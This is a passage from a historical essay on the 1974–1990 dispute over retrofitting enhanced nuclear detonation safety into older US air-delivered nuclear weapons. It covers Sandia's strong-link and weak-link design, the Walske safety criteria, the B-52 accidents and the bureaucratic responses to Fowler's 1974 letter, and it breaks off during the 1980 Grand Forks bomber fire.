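# The resistance to enhanced nuclear detonation safety in the US stockpile, 1974 to 1990

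## What was enhanced nuclear detonation safety, and why was it developed?

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) is a way of designing a nuclear weapon so that a fire, a crash or an electrical fault will not set off a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico, developed it between 1968 and 1972. The design encloses the parts needed for detonation and lets electricity reach them only after a distinctive arming signal that no accident is likely to imitate. In a severe accident, an essential part fails early and leaves the weapon inoperable. New American weapons began to carry ENDS in the later 1970s. In a letter of 15 November 1974, Sandia called for older air-delivered weapons to be retrofitted, retired or replaced. The last weapon in dispute, a short-range bomber-carried missile called SRAM-A, stayed on alert without ENDS until June 1990.

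A civilian agency and the military shared responsibility for these weapons. The civilian agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975, then the Energy Research and Development Administration, and from 1977 the Department of Energy. It oversaw three laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designed most of what surrounds it, including the electrical system that arms and fires it. The Defense Department and the armed services set the military requirements and held the finished weapons. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command flew the long-range bombers. The Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee dealt with the civilian agency.

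The fullest history is Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, which covers nearly five decades of "S2C", Sandia's shorthand for safety, security and control. William Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968. He is frank about the laboratory's own lapses, but he was on one side of the dispute, so his account is better evidence of what Sandia did than of why others resisted.

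### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use and never work otherwise. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The two requirements call for opposite wiring. To make a device more likely to work, an engineer adds a second part in parallel, so that the device works if either part does. The designers of the first bombs often did this, since some of their parts were household oven timers. To make a device less likely to work by accident, an engineer adds a switch in the line, but the switch could stick when the weapon is needed. The Army objected for this reason when Sandia pressed for an extra switch on ballistic missile warheads in the late 1950s.

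The conflict hardly arose in peacetime with the first bombs, because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only in preparation for war. Without the capsule, a bomb that burned in storage could not produce a nuclear explosion. Stevens calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic". In the mid-1950s, designers moved to the sealed pit, in which the plutonium or uranium core is placed inside its shell of high explosive at the factory and stays there. Sealed weapons made better use of scarce material, needed less upkeep and could be kept ready for use. But they always contained everything a nuclear explosion needs except electrical energy in the right place, so safety in an accident became a matter of probability.

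An accident to such a weapon can go wrong in two ways. If electricity reaches the detonators as it would in war, the explosive squeezes the core and causes a nuclear detonation, possibly at full power. If heat or impact sets off the explosive at a single point, the blast is an ordinary chemical one, but it scatters plutonium into the air as particles fine enough to inhale, which can cause cancer. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by an expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, estimated that an explosion of one typical weapon's high explosive could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres downwind and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up. A fire without an explosion would contaminate about one square kilometre. This second kind of accident is serious but much smaller than a nuclear detonation, and ENDS deals only with the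 nuclear detonation.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Three B-52 crashes in the 1960s shaped the thinking behind enhanced nuclear detonation safety. At the time, Strategic Air Command kept B-52s in the air around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard.

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One came down under its parachute with little damage, and the other broke apart when it hit the ground. Neither exploded. Parker Jones, who supervised one of Sandia's safety groups, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that Weaver describes. Jones wrote that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb that came down by parachute, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", which was in the safe position.

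The fourth mechanism worked, but a single case cannot show how often it would have. Jones also pointed to instances in which crews had flown with that same switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. The accident exposed a design flaw as well. Some of the mechanisms were meant to recognise a real bomb drop, but as Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, an accidental drop creates essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one. Classification rules kept Stevens from discussing the wreckage, but he adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to the accident, and the kits were waiting for the Air Force to install them. The bombs of that type then went into storage until the work was complete.

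In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, on the Spanish coast, and dropped four weapons. The high explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium; American crews shipped some 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation back to the United States. A third weapon was found on land, and the Navy recovered the fourth from the sea in April. The crash showed how readily conventional explosive detonates on impact and how much trouble the plutonium then causes. It showed little about the risk of a nuclear detonation, except that the explosive in these two weapons went off without producing a nuclear yield.

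Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. Fire and impact destroyed all four weapons and their high explosive detonated, but again there was no nuclear yield. The clean-up took four months. The accident showed that a weapon might have to stay safe through a crash and a fuel fire together. It also ended the airborne alert, which the Air Force had already cut back after Palomares.

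Bombers continued to stand alert on the ground, armed and ready to leave within minutes, and this had its own hazards. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana during an alert exercise and caught fire, and parts of its five weapons burned. When Stevens and two colleagues surveyed the risks of plutonium contamination in 1971, they considered weapons in transport and aircraft standing alert the most worrying.

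### The Walske criteria

Before 1968, a typical warhead was formally required to have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental nuclear detonation during storage, transport and handling. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, saw that the requirement didn't specify whether this limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile.

Stevens reconstructs the arithmetic. Suppose the limit applies to each weapon, and suppose the country has about 10,000 of them. For risks this small the total is very nearly the sum of the parts:

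- 10,000 weapons × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

So a stockpile in which every weapon met the requirement could still carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. No official could defend that in public. Sandia's engineers explained that they had meant something else, namely one in a million for each weapon that is actually in an accident. Walske therefore split the requirement. For the ordinary life of a weapon he wanted a limit a thousand times stricter, one in a billion, which gives:

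- 10,000 weapons × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

His letter of 14 March 1968 set both limits. In normal environments, where a weapon has to survive and still work, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments such as a crash or fire, where the weapon need not work afterwards, the limit is one in a million per accident or exposure. A companion rule that April required that if the high explosive is detonated at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Weapons that meet this rule are called "one-point safe".

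The figure of one in 100,000 covers only normal conditions. Accidents add to that risk, by an amount that depends on how many weapons are involved. The accidents at Palomares and Thule involved eight weapons in total. At one in a million each, those eight would add eight in a million to the national risk, compared with ten in a million for the entire stockpile in storage. Even if every weapon met the safety standard, a good part of the risk would come from how the Air Force flew and parked its bombers.

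Walske wrote the letter for the requirements documents of future weapons, and it did not by itself oblige anyone to alter the thousands already in service. It also recorded an understanding, based on informal talks with the AEC and its laboratories, that the new standards would not lengthen weapon development or raise its cost. This was optimistic, because nobody yet knew how to show that a weapon met the standards.

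The accident record could not show that the risk of a nuclear detonation was as low as one in a million per accident. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is compatible with a risk as high as about nine in a hundred. The early accidents also included bombs with removable capsules, which could hardly have produced a nuclear detonation. Establishing a risk of one in a million from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation.

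### Sandia's safety groups

Some staff inside the laboratory were already pressing for a better method. In 1966 Robert Peurifoy, a manager who had worked on weapon electrical systems since the early 1950s, started an exchange of essays with colleagues on nuclear safety. He proposed that the switch holding a bomb safe should respond only to a special signal. The existing switches ran on 28 volts of direct current, the same as a bomber's own wiring. Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore branch, complained more bluntly in a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that the laboratory had far more people assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Peurifoy, later the leading advocate of retrofits, was at one point Brumleve's manager and declined to approve his report for publication; the judgement at the time was that its evidence did not support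 its conclusions. Management withdrew the memo and filed a single copy, but it had already started an argument.

In February 1968 Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, called what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. That July the laboratory raised nuclear safety to department level and put Stevens in charge. Under him, Stanley Spray led a new division, with a staffing goal of six, to find a new approach to safe design. Stevens remembers something like a bet that the group would produce an improvement of orders of magnitude within about two years or disband. He is not sure the bet was real, but he ran the group as if it were.

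The group began by giving up on exhaustive calculation. As a trial, its members had Sandia's fastest scientific computer look for every way the circuit of an imaginary electric stove could fail. The stove was an unclassified stand-in with roughly as much switching as an early nuclear weapon, and there were far too many possible failures to examine. Stevens had also watched contractors claim accident probabilities with eleven zeros and no data to support them, so he asked for an approach that did not depend on such numbers. The engineers would decide beforehand how a weapon should behave in a fire, design it around a few simple physical properties, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. Predicting how existing designs would behave was hopeless, since the engineers' own tests were showing how erratic burned hardware could be. They had an outline by the middle of 1969 and briefed the Defense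 Department on it in late 1970. The House Armed Services Committee panel dates the finished concept to 1972 and its first use in the stockpile to 1977, in the Air Force's B61-5 bomb.

Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, gave his name to the 1974 letter about the older weapons. Richard Brodie, a mathematician and former fighter pilot, had been an Air Force colonel and executive secretary of the Military Liaison Committee before Peurifoy hired him in 1976. He then drew up Sandia's programme for improving the stockpile. Peurifoy became director of weapon development in 1973 and a vice president ten years later, which gave the cause a fairly senior advocate.

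### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers sum up ENDS in three words, for which Donnell gives formal definitions.

Isolation is "the predictable separation of weapon elements from compatible energy", meaning energy that could make them work. The designers put the parts essential to detonation inside a continuous barrier and call the space within it the exclusion region. A photographer's darkroom works the same way. Any light will ruin the film, but a photographer who makes the walls opaque doesn't have to list every lamp or headlight that might shine on the building, and only has to worry about the door. The barrier likewise spares the engineer from having to list every loose wire in a wrecked bomber.

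The second principle, incompatibility, concerns the openings in the barrier. Arming signals must get through for the weapon to work, but they need a way in that an accident cannot use. Each opening therefore has a strong link, a robust switch that blocks electrical energy until it receives the right input. The old 28-volt switch might operate if one stray wire touched another. The strong link requires a long, specific pattern called the unique signal, which has to come from outside because the bomb holds no copy of it. By Weaver's account, a wrong pattern makes the switch lock itself permanently in the safe state. The system resembles a permissive action link, the coded lock that stops unauthorised people from using a weapon, but its purpose is to prevent accidental arming, and Sandia deliberately kept the two apart.

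A long enough fuel fire will eventually open a hole in any barrier, so the design also relies on inoperability. The designers choose a part without which the weapon cannot detonate, such as a capacitor, and make it from something that fails at a temperature well below the one that would breach the barrier or the strong links. This part, called the weak link, works like the small fuse in many coffee makers, which melts if the machine overheats and permanently disables it before it can start a fire. In a moderate fire the barrier holds, and in a fierce one the weak link fails before the barrier does. The weak link and strong links sit close together so that the same fire reaches both. The engineer therefore needs to know only which part fails first, not how hot the fire will get.

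The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the failure rates of two strong links. The House Armed Services Committee panel credits a single strong link with keeping out stray energy to better than one part in a thousand, over a very broad range of accidents. Two links then give 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently, as Weaver stresses, and that assumption is the weakest point in the case for the number. In the panel's description, one link responds to the coded signal and the other to the motion of a proper flight. A fall like the one at Goldsboro might supply something close to that motion, leaving only the coded link to keep out stray energy. The panel conceded that nobody could physically confirm such figures for every contingency, but it still wanted ENDS in every weapon, and reasonably so. The argument that the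 design is much safer than a 28-volt switch rests on melting points and on signals that do not occur by accident, so it holds even if the true figure is some way off one in a million.

### Insensitive high explosive

These safety features would not have prevented the scattering of plutonium at Palomares. Even if a weapon's strong and weak links work perfectly, a crash can still set off the high explosive around its core if that explosive is the conventional kind. The remedy is insensitive high explosive, which first entered the stockpile in 1979. According to the panel, conventional explosive may detonate on hitting something at about 100 miles an hour, whereas the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 miles an hour or more.

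Insensitive explosive makes a warhead larger and heavier for the same yield because it carries only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive. Because it is also central to the nuclear design, the panel wrote of replacing old warheads with new ones that contain it. ENDS is part of the electrical system, and the panel thought it relatively simple and inexpensive. It was therefore much easier to request ENDS than insensitive explosive for a weapon already on a bomber.

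## What did the Sandia engineers ask for in 1974, and how were they answered?

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the existing stockpile in light of what the laboratory had learned about fires and crashes, and had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft needed attention first. According to Stevens, he initially proposed fitting ENDS to only four older bombs whose deployment exposed them to accidents: the B28FI, the B43, the B57 and the B61-1. Glenn Fowler, the vice president he reported to, agreed and got the proposal a hearing before Small Staff, the council of Sandia's top managers.

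### The managers' objections

Ray Reynolds of Sandia gave the briefing on 1 February 1974. Reactions ranged from indifference to outright opposition, which came from Tom Cook, the vice president who ran the Livermore branch, and Al Narath, the vice president who ran research. They argued that recommending a retrofit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take resources away from challenging research. Their view prevailed. Stevens, who describes these reactions, was on the other side and qualifies his description with "reportedly", so Cook and Narath may have made a better case than he presents.

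Jack Howard, by then executive vice president, was the most senior manager with a history of backing safety work, but he stayed out of the argument. He had called the 1968 safety review, and a later tribute, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Labs honors former executive for nuclear weapons work*, quotes a colleague's view that he "saw the need to really aggressively pursue nuclear weapons safety". Tributes tend to be generous, but Stevens also thought Howard's record should have made him an ally. Stevens's explanation is that Howard had played no part in developing this particular proposal.

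The worry about Sandia's reputation is the weakest of the three objections, though it has some merit. The laboratory had designed the older weapons to the requirements of their day, which were written on the assumption that a bomb would spend most of its life in a storage bunker. Bombers then began to stand alert with the bombs aboard. Sandia's safety group learned how badly the old switches might behave only after 1968, once it had burned and crushed enough hardware. Engineers who met a 1958 requirement had little to apologise for if, fifteen years later, both the use of the weapon and the state of knowledge had changed. Sandia had also retrofitted stockpiled weapons before. Between 1959 and 1961 it added environmental sensing devices, which respond to the conditions of a real delivery, and it went on designing the country's weapons afterwards.

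Some of the knowledge predated 1974. Parker Jones had written his memo on the Goldsboro switch in 1969, and reports of faulty switching went back to 1961. When the warhead for the SRAM missile entered the stockpile in February 1972, Sandia had already had the outline of a better design for more than two years. A critic could fairly have asked how that happened, and Sandia would have found it awkward to answer. But the laboratory would face that embarrassment whenever the facts came out, and waiting could only make it worse. Its managers could say that nobody had put the problem to them before the February briefing, but that excuse would not have covered a bomb going off in a runway fire in 1975.

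### General Graves

In April 1974, Fowler and Peurifoy bypassed their colleagues and took the briefing to Major General Ernest Graves in Washington. Graves, an Army officer, headed the AEC's weapons side as assistant general manager for military application. By then the two engineers had expanded their proposal to include insensitive high explosive, which was far enough along to be a realistic option. Stevens describes Graves and his staff as "passive recipients", and Fowler and Peurifoy then decided to put their concerns in writing.

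Graves did, however, write to Fowler on 12 September about the requirements for future weapons. He suggested that they should have to meet current safety standards even when they receive fault signals, meaning stray electrical signals from a damaged or miswired aircraft. He had therefore accepted the engineers' main technical point for weapons that did not yet exist. Applying it to weapons already loaded on aircraft was harder. A new requirement costs little during design, whereas a retrofit means building kits and taking weapons out of service to install them. Fowler made this gap between future and existing weapons the starting point of his letter.

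### The letter of 15 November

Charles Burks, who managed Sandia's B61 bomb programme, drafted the letter and Fowler signed it. The text is in an appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). Fowler began by explaining that most air-delivered weapons in the stockpile were based on requirements that envisaged "long periods of igloo storage and some brief exposure to transportation environments". In the early 1960s practice changed to widespread alert on the ground and in the air. From 1968 the planning documents for new weapons gradually came to describe accidents more realistically, but the weapons already built stayed as they were. This history is a good answer to Cook and Narath's first objection, because it explains the shortcomings without faulting anyone's work.

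Fowler then quoted Graves's September suggestion back to him and agreed with it. For bombs on aircraft, he added, experience had demonstrated the need, because the direct-current switch that keeps a bomb safe had operated in many incidents when it shouldn't have. A switch of this kind had worked at Goldsboro. An attachment summarised the faults from 1961 to 1974. The newest bombs under development, the B61-3, the B61-4 and the B77, would resist such faults because they could not begin to arm without a unique signal. Fowler cautioned that this protection would last only while an override on those weapons stayed in its normal position.

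A table listed the safety requirements each older weapon had met when it entered service. For some, fire was the only accident condition the requirements covered. The fullest list included fire, shock, the crash of an F-4 fighter, flying fragments, nuclear radiation, lightning and flooding. By 1974 standards, every air-delivered weapon in the stockpile fell short. Fowler gave three causes. No one could count on the existing safety devices to stay in a safe state through an accident, current might bypass them through "charred organic plastics or melted solder", and stray voltage might operate them.

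He proposed either removing seven types of weapon from the stockpile or fitting them with two independent safety devices built on the strong-link and weak-link principle. He also proposed replacing four other types with new bombs.

| Weapon | What it was | What Fowler recommended |
|---|---|---|
| W25 | Warhead of the Genie air-defence rocket | Retire or retrofit |
| W28 | Warhead of the Hound Dog, a bomber-carried missile | Retire or retrofit |
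| B57, anti-submarine version | Naval depth bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B53 | Very large strategic bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B61-0, B61-1 and B61-2 | Early versions of the B61 bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| W69 | Warhead of the SRAM missile | Retire or retrofit |
| W72 | Warhead of the Walleye glide bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B28 EX and RE | Bombs carried outside the aircraft | Replace with the B61-3, B61-4, B61-5 and B77 |
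| B28FI | Strategic bomb carried by B-52s | Replace with the B77 |
| B43 | Bomb for fighters and bombers | Replace with the B61-3, B61-4, B61-5 and B77 |
| B57, tactical version | Bomb for fighter aircraft | Replace with a new tactical bomb, a NATO bomb or both |

Since February, the proposal had expanded to cover missiles and rockets as well as bombs, but it now asked for less on some of the weapons Peurifoy had started with. He had wanted to retrofit the B28FI and the B43, while the letter would have left both unchanged until new bombs arrived. To that extent Fowler had accepted the managers' second argument, perhaps because he thought replacement was a better use of money, or perhaps because he was asking for what he could get. The plan for these four types depended on bombs that were not yet in the stockpile.

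The timetable was also long, running from 1975 to 1985 by Stevens's account, for a joint programme of the civilian agency and the Defense Department. If the work went at an even pace, the average weapon would wait five years to be modified, and the last ones would stand alert unmodified for nearly ten.

In the letter, Sandia asked the AEC to recommend keeping the weapons off quick reaction alert until they were retrofitted or retired, except for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risks of keeping them on alert. The interim request was important because retrofits would take years, whereas the Air Force could take aircraft off alert in an afternoon. It was also the request most likely to cause offence, because a laboratory that designed electrical parts was commenting on how Strategic Air Command ran its bombers.

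Graves had told Fowler in a conversation that month that safety improvements for these weapons belonged within a broader plan to modernise the stockpile. Fowler closed by accepting this, and hoped that "the urgency associated with the safety question" would get the plan moving. This was a concession, because anyone planning modernisation has to weigh safety against military usefulness, production capacity and the price of new weapons.

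### The effect of putting it in writing

The six-page letter was classified secret. All nineteen copies went to the AEC and its three laboratories. Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, got one, as did Tom Cook, who had opposed the idea in February. Nobody at the Defense Department was sent a copy, so it was up to Graves to take the warning to the Secretary.

Fowler signed as a vice president but presented the recommendations as Sandia's own, although Small Staff had declined to support the original proposal. The explanation at the time was that Fowler was the right person to sign because all the weapons came from the partnership between Sandia's Albuquerque site and Los Alamos, so Livermore was not involved. Stevens calls this "the official story", apparently with some doubt.

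Fowler's letter left a much fuller record than a briefing would have. It had a date, a reference number and a list of recipients, and it listed the weapons and what should be done with each of them. An official who had only been briefed could do nothing and, after an accident, say that the danger had seemed speculative or that nobody had asked him for a decision. But any board of inquiry would have found the letter within days, so someone would now have to defend the choice to do nothing. Peurifoy said later that the letter had destroyed plausible deniability. However, the public could not read it, and it did not oblige anyone to modify a single bomb. It put pressure only on people who could imagine having to face a future investigation.

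Donald Cotter had been an engineer at Sandia before becoming the Secretary of Defense's assistant for atomic energy and chairman of the Military Liaison Committee. Some people in the Defense Department called Fowler's message "the Halloween letter" because it had supposedly shocked him. Cotter reportedly asked who the engineers thought they were, since the stockpile belonged to his department, which considered it safe. The military did hold the weapons, but the civilian agency that received the letter shared responsibility for their safety. When Cotter and Graves later came to Sandia to see burned weapon parts, both reacted angrily.

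### The reply by study

No order was given to retrofit the seven types or to restrict alert. Stevens describes the response as mostly "delaying actions in the guise of requiring detailed safety studies" of each weapon. The Defense Department and the AEC's successor began a joint study in 1975, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff started their own the same year.

Some of this was reasonable. Fowler had called his findings interim, and Sandia's review of the stockpile, under way since 1970, wasn't finished. Engineers also had to study each weapon before they could design a retrofit kit for it, and the AEC had only two months left before its successor took over. But these reasons didn't apply to the request about alert. Which missions were absolutely necessary was a question about war plans, and the Defense Department could have answered it without studying the weapons.

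One result came quickly, for a new weapon. Richard Brodie, then still Cotter's executive secretary, had insensitive high explosive made mandatory for the B77.

A paper of 24 April 1975, which Sandia National Laboratories reprinted in the same appendix as the letter, gives a view from the military side that doesn't depend on Stevens. It is unsigned, but written on behalf of the Defense Department. One of the outside criticisms it lists is that some weapons did not meet current standards of safety in accidents, and the writer doesn't dispute this. The writer is mainly concerned with what the criticism might lead to, and says the department's response "must minimize the constraints to our nuclear deterrent forces". The paper also warns that an accident with a nuclear yield could have serious consequences for the alert posture. On this view, the reason to improve safety was to protect the alert,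 whereas Fowler had asked for the alert to be cut back for the sake of safety.

The paper did not oppose modifying old weapons. It pointed out that no new weapon begun in 1975 would enter the stockpile before 1980, which is a fair reply to Cook and Narath's argument for waiting. In the meantime, it said, the department should consider retirements, changes in deployment, new procedures and modifications. But the stockpile then held about sixty types and versions of weapon, and the writer wanted a joint review of it first. Even measures that needed no new hardware would wait until the review was complete.

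## What evidence did the engineers have, and how was it disputed?

The joint review had to judge a claim by Sandia's engineers that nobody could predict what an older bomb's electrical parts would do if its aircraft burned. The engineers did not say that the bomb would probably explode. The National Security Archive, the research group that published Stevens's history, says the worry was that "severe environmental insults" could induce a detonation. A bomb might well go through a hundred fires without detonating, but Walske's limit was one in a million per accident, and an engineer who doesn't know how the hardware will behave can't certify that it meets such a limit.

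This put the burden of proof on whoever called the weapons safe, and the Defense Department did not accept it. According to *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, the department argued that "the magnitude of the safety problems is not readily apparent". The objection had some merit, because in 1970 Stevens and Don Gregson, his counterpart at Sandia's Livermore branch, had agreed not to put probabilities on their safety analyses. When officials asked how big the danger was, Sandia therefore gave them no number and instead showed them an exhibit of burned hardware.

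### Burned and crushed hardware

From 1969 to 1972, Stanley Spray's group and several of Sandia's materials specialists studied how fire and other severe damage affect the ordinary materials in a weapon's wiring. They hoped to write a handbook on how such materials behave in accidents, like the ones engineers already had for normal conditions. Stevens calls this aim naive. The staff tested bare materials, such as the plastic coatings on copper wire, for about two years, then moved on to finished parts, such as circuit boards sealed in plastic.

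The problem was the plastic that designers use to insulate wires from one another. When it gets hot enough without oxygen, it permanently breaks down into char, which conducts electricity. Sandia staff called the graph of this change the Kepler curve, after Glen Kepler, whose department did the work. By early 1972 they had concluded that, within a certain range of temperatures and times, they should expect short circuits in every combination of board and plastic they had tested.

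In a fire, a warhead's circuit diagram no longer shows designers which parts connect. The new connections depend on which pieces of plastic get hot, how hot they get, and for how long. These conditions differ from one accident to the next, which is why the group used the word "unpredictable" so often. Weaver notes that unintended connections can also form when wires from opposite sides of a warhead touch or an impact forces a switch closed. Schlosser describes heat-sensitive fuses whose solder was meant to melt and break the circuit, but could flow back and reconnect it.

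A circuit board from the W72, the warhead of the Walleye glide bomb, became the emblem of the work. Sandia had just finished developing the weapon, and the factories had made about five. In a test, engineers sent a very high current through the board's ground circuit, the wiring meant to drain stray current safely. The current charred the plastic, spattered metal, and left conducting paths between circuits that had been separate. Sandia's managers at once urged the civilian agency to stop production and recall the weapons already made. Engineers then added fuses to limit the current in those weapons and in the rest of the production run.

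Sandia's managers could admit a fault in their own design when the fix involved five weapons that had not yet reached a base. The fuses corrected only that fault, and the W72 was still on Fowler's list in November 1974 because it lacked strong links, weak links and an exclusion region.

Some of the evidence came from electrical faults in aircraft in service, with no fire involved. Fowler had attached a list of such faults to his letter, and more occurred afterward. In December 1977 Sandia told the Department of Energy that the F-4 fighter had had at least five faults in four years of a kind that could feed stray voltage into a bomb. In one of them, the voltage operated a safety component.

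The laboratory work supports well the engineers' claim that designers can't count on boards to stay insulated, since a single board that shorts where it shouldn't is enough to show this. But the tests on boards and wire coatings don't show how often a burning weapon would detonate. Detonation requires the right kind of electrical power to reach the right parts in the right order, and the tests don't measure how often that would happen.

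### The Burned Board briefings

In a secluded high bay of Building 892 at Sandia, the engineers displayed weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in the laboratory's tests or in real accidents. Spray explained them to visitors in a talk called the Burned Board briefing, after the W72 board. Cotter and Graves, who reacted so angrily, were among the early visitors.

Stevens estimated in mid-1985 that the engineers had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people since January 1975. By 1990 the total had reached about 5,000 people. These are a participant's estimates, but the order of magnitude is probably right. Only about 800 of the first 2,200 came from outside Sandia, including secretaries of military departments, generals and admirals, chairmen of the Military Liaison Committee and panels of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. The other 1,400 or so worked at Sandia, where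 the people designing the next weapons could act on the briefings without asking the Pentagon.

A display of burned parts is persuasive, but it is a selected sample, since nobody exhibits the boards that survived a fire intact. A general could reasonably come away believing that old wiring behaves oddly when it burns, but still not know whether this was his most urgent problem.

### Twenty-three weapons in fires

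Critics of the engineers also made a nontechnical argument, that no American weapon had ever gone off by accident. Weaver quotes a military statement from the 1960s that the chances of such an accident were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". As late as 1990, the House Armed Services Committee panel commended the two departments for their record, although it also recommended ENDS for every weapon.

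Schlosser reports that by about 1968 accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire, and none had detonated. He asks whether that proves anything about the twenty-fourth. He doesn't work out an answer, and neither does Stevens, but the calculation is short. Suppose each exposure carries the same chance of a detonation, p. The chance of 23 exposures in a row without one is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 23 times. To find the largest p that is compatible with the record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, set this equal to 0.05:

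- (1 − p)²³ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12

The record therefore leaves room for a risk of up to about 12 per cent per exposure. This is a ceiling, and the true figure could be far below it. The trouble is that the record hardly helps to decide how far:

| If the chance of a detonation per exposure were | the chance of 23 clean exposures would be |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 9 per cent |
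| 1 in 100 | 79 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998 per cent |

The 23 clean exposures were evidence against the idea that burning weapons usually explode, but nobody at Sandia believed that. A weapon with a one-in-a-hundred risk per exposure would be ten thousand times more dangerous than Walske's limit allowed, and it would still produce a clean record over 23 exposures about four times out of five. The same equation, with p set at one in a million, gives the requirement of about three million clean exposures.

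The calculation assumes that the count is complete, that all the weapons were equally dangerous and that each exposure was independent of the others. None of these assumptions is quite true, and correcting them mostly weakens the evidence. Some early weapons had removable capsules, so burning one proves little about a sealed weapon. Weapons also burned in groups, with five aboard the bomber at Bunker Hill and four at Thule. If the 23 weapons had been in only eight separate fires, and all the weapons in each fire had the same outcome, the ceiling would rise from 12 per cent to 31 per cent.

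Staff at Sandia had debated a similar question in 1969. Carl Carlson, a close colleague of Stevens, circulated a memo on what the history of weapon operations implied about the risk of a detonation. Tom Brumleve replied that he would rather collect data on how individual components performed in the routine testing of stockpiled weapons. Routine tests would have supplied far more trials than accidents could, but they show how intact parts behave, and the question was about parts that had burned. Weaver makes the general point by citing the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

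### The joint safety study of 1975 and 1976

The study that the Defense Department and the civilian agency set up in answer to Fowler's letter had a precedent in the early 1970s. An Army officer had told Carl Walske that his one-in-a-million limit applied only to the warhead, and that Safeguard, a new anti-missile system, had to meet a looser limit as a whole. Walske objected, then asked whether even the looser figure could be supported. No one spoke until Stevens told him that it might hold in normal conditions, but that the hardware would respond unpredictably in an accident.

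Walske ordered a special assessment. Jack Hickman, one of Stevens's staff, found that a single short circuit from a large generator could defeat a safety switch in the Sprint missile's launch circuits and set off the launch functions. The designers corrected the fault. The assessors judged other conditions unpredictable and impossible to correct in time, so new rules forbade crews to connect the warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo. This was awkward for the Army, but it went ahead with the deployment. An official could therefore act on a finding of "unpredictable", without a probability, by changing a procedure rather than the hardware. Fowler used the same reasoning when he asked for older bombs to be taken off alert.

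The Military Liaison Committee approved the joint study's charter on 6 May 1975. The study covered the whole stockpile, not just the air-delivered weapons in Fowler's letter, and was supposed to take a year. The three services and the civilian agency each formed technical working groups. A steering group above them kept their methods uniform, settled conflicts and decided which weapons to examine first. Stevens praises the services and the laboratories for choosing members who understood the hardware over those experienced in the older, qualitative safety reviews.

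Spray and his colleague Jay Grear designed the method and persuaded the others to use it. They gave the charter's phrase "modern safety standards" a single definition so that Navy and Air Force groups would apply the same standard. They also devised a scale that the groups used to rate how safely each weapon's hardware would respond to an accident. A severity-likelihood index then ranked the accidents themselves. In an example for a missile re-entry vehicle, these include an aircraft crash with fire, an aircraft fuel fire, lightning and a collision with a fuel truck. The ratings and rankings were meant to help decide what to fix first. If two weapons had equally poor ratings, one that might be exposed to a fuel fire should come ahead of one whose worst likely accident was milder.

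The working groups agreed with Sandia's basic conclusion that the behaviour of older weapons in severe accidents was unpredictable. This was not a wholly independent check, because Sandia staff had written the method. But the groups also included people from the other two weapons laboratories and from the armed services, who did not want to hear that their weapons were substandard. After 1976 it was difficult to dismiss unpredictability as the worry of a few Sandia engineers. The study still gave no figure for the chance of a detonation, so the size of the risk remained open to question, as it had been in 1974.

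The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a parallel study, but its members left accidental detonation to the joint study and concentrated on preventing unauthorised use. They did not share their results with Sandia, even though Bill Hoagland of Sandia had worked full time on their study at their invitation.

### Grand Forks and Damascus

On the night of 15 September 1980, an engine caught fire on a B-52 standing alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. According to War History Online's *A B-52 Bomber Fire Almost Caused a Chernobyl-Like Incident in North Dakota*, a maintenance crew had assembled a fuel strainer wrongly, which let too much fuel reach the engine. The aircrew jumped clear and ran. Strong winds turned the fire into a kind of flamethrower, as Prairie Public's *January 27* (2023) describes it, and it burned for hours while firefighters hosed the bomb bay and its paint blistered.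 People at the base called Strategic Air Command and Boeing, the aircraft's manufacturer, but nobody knew what to do.

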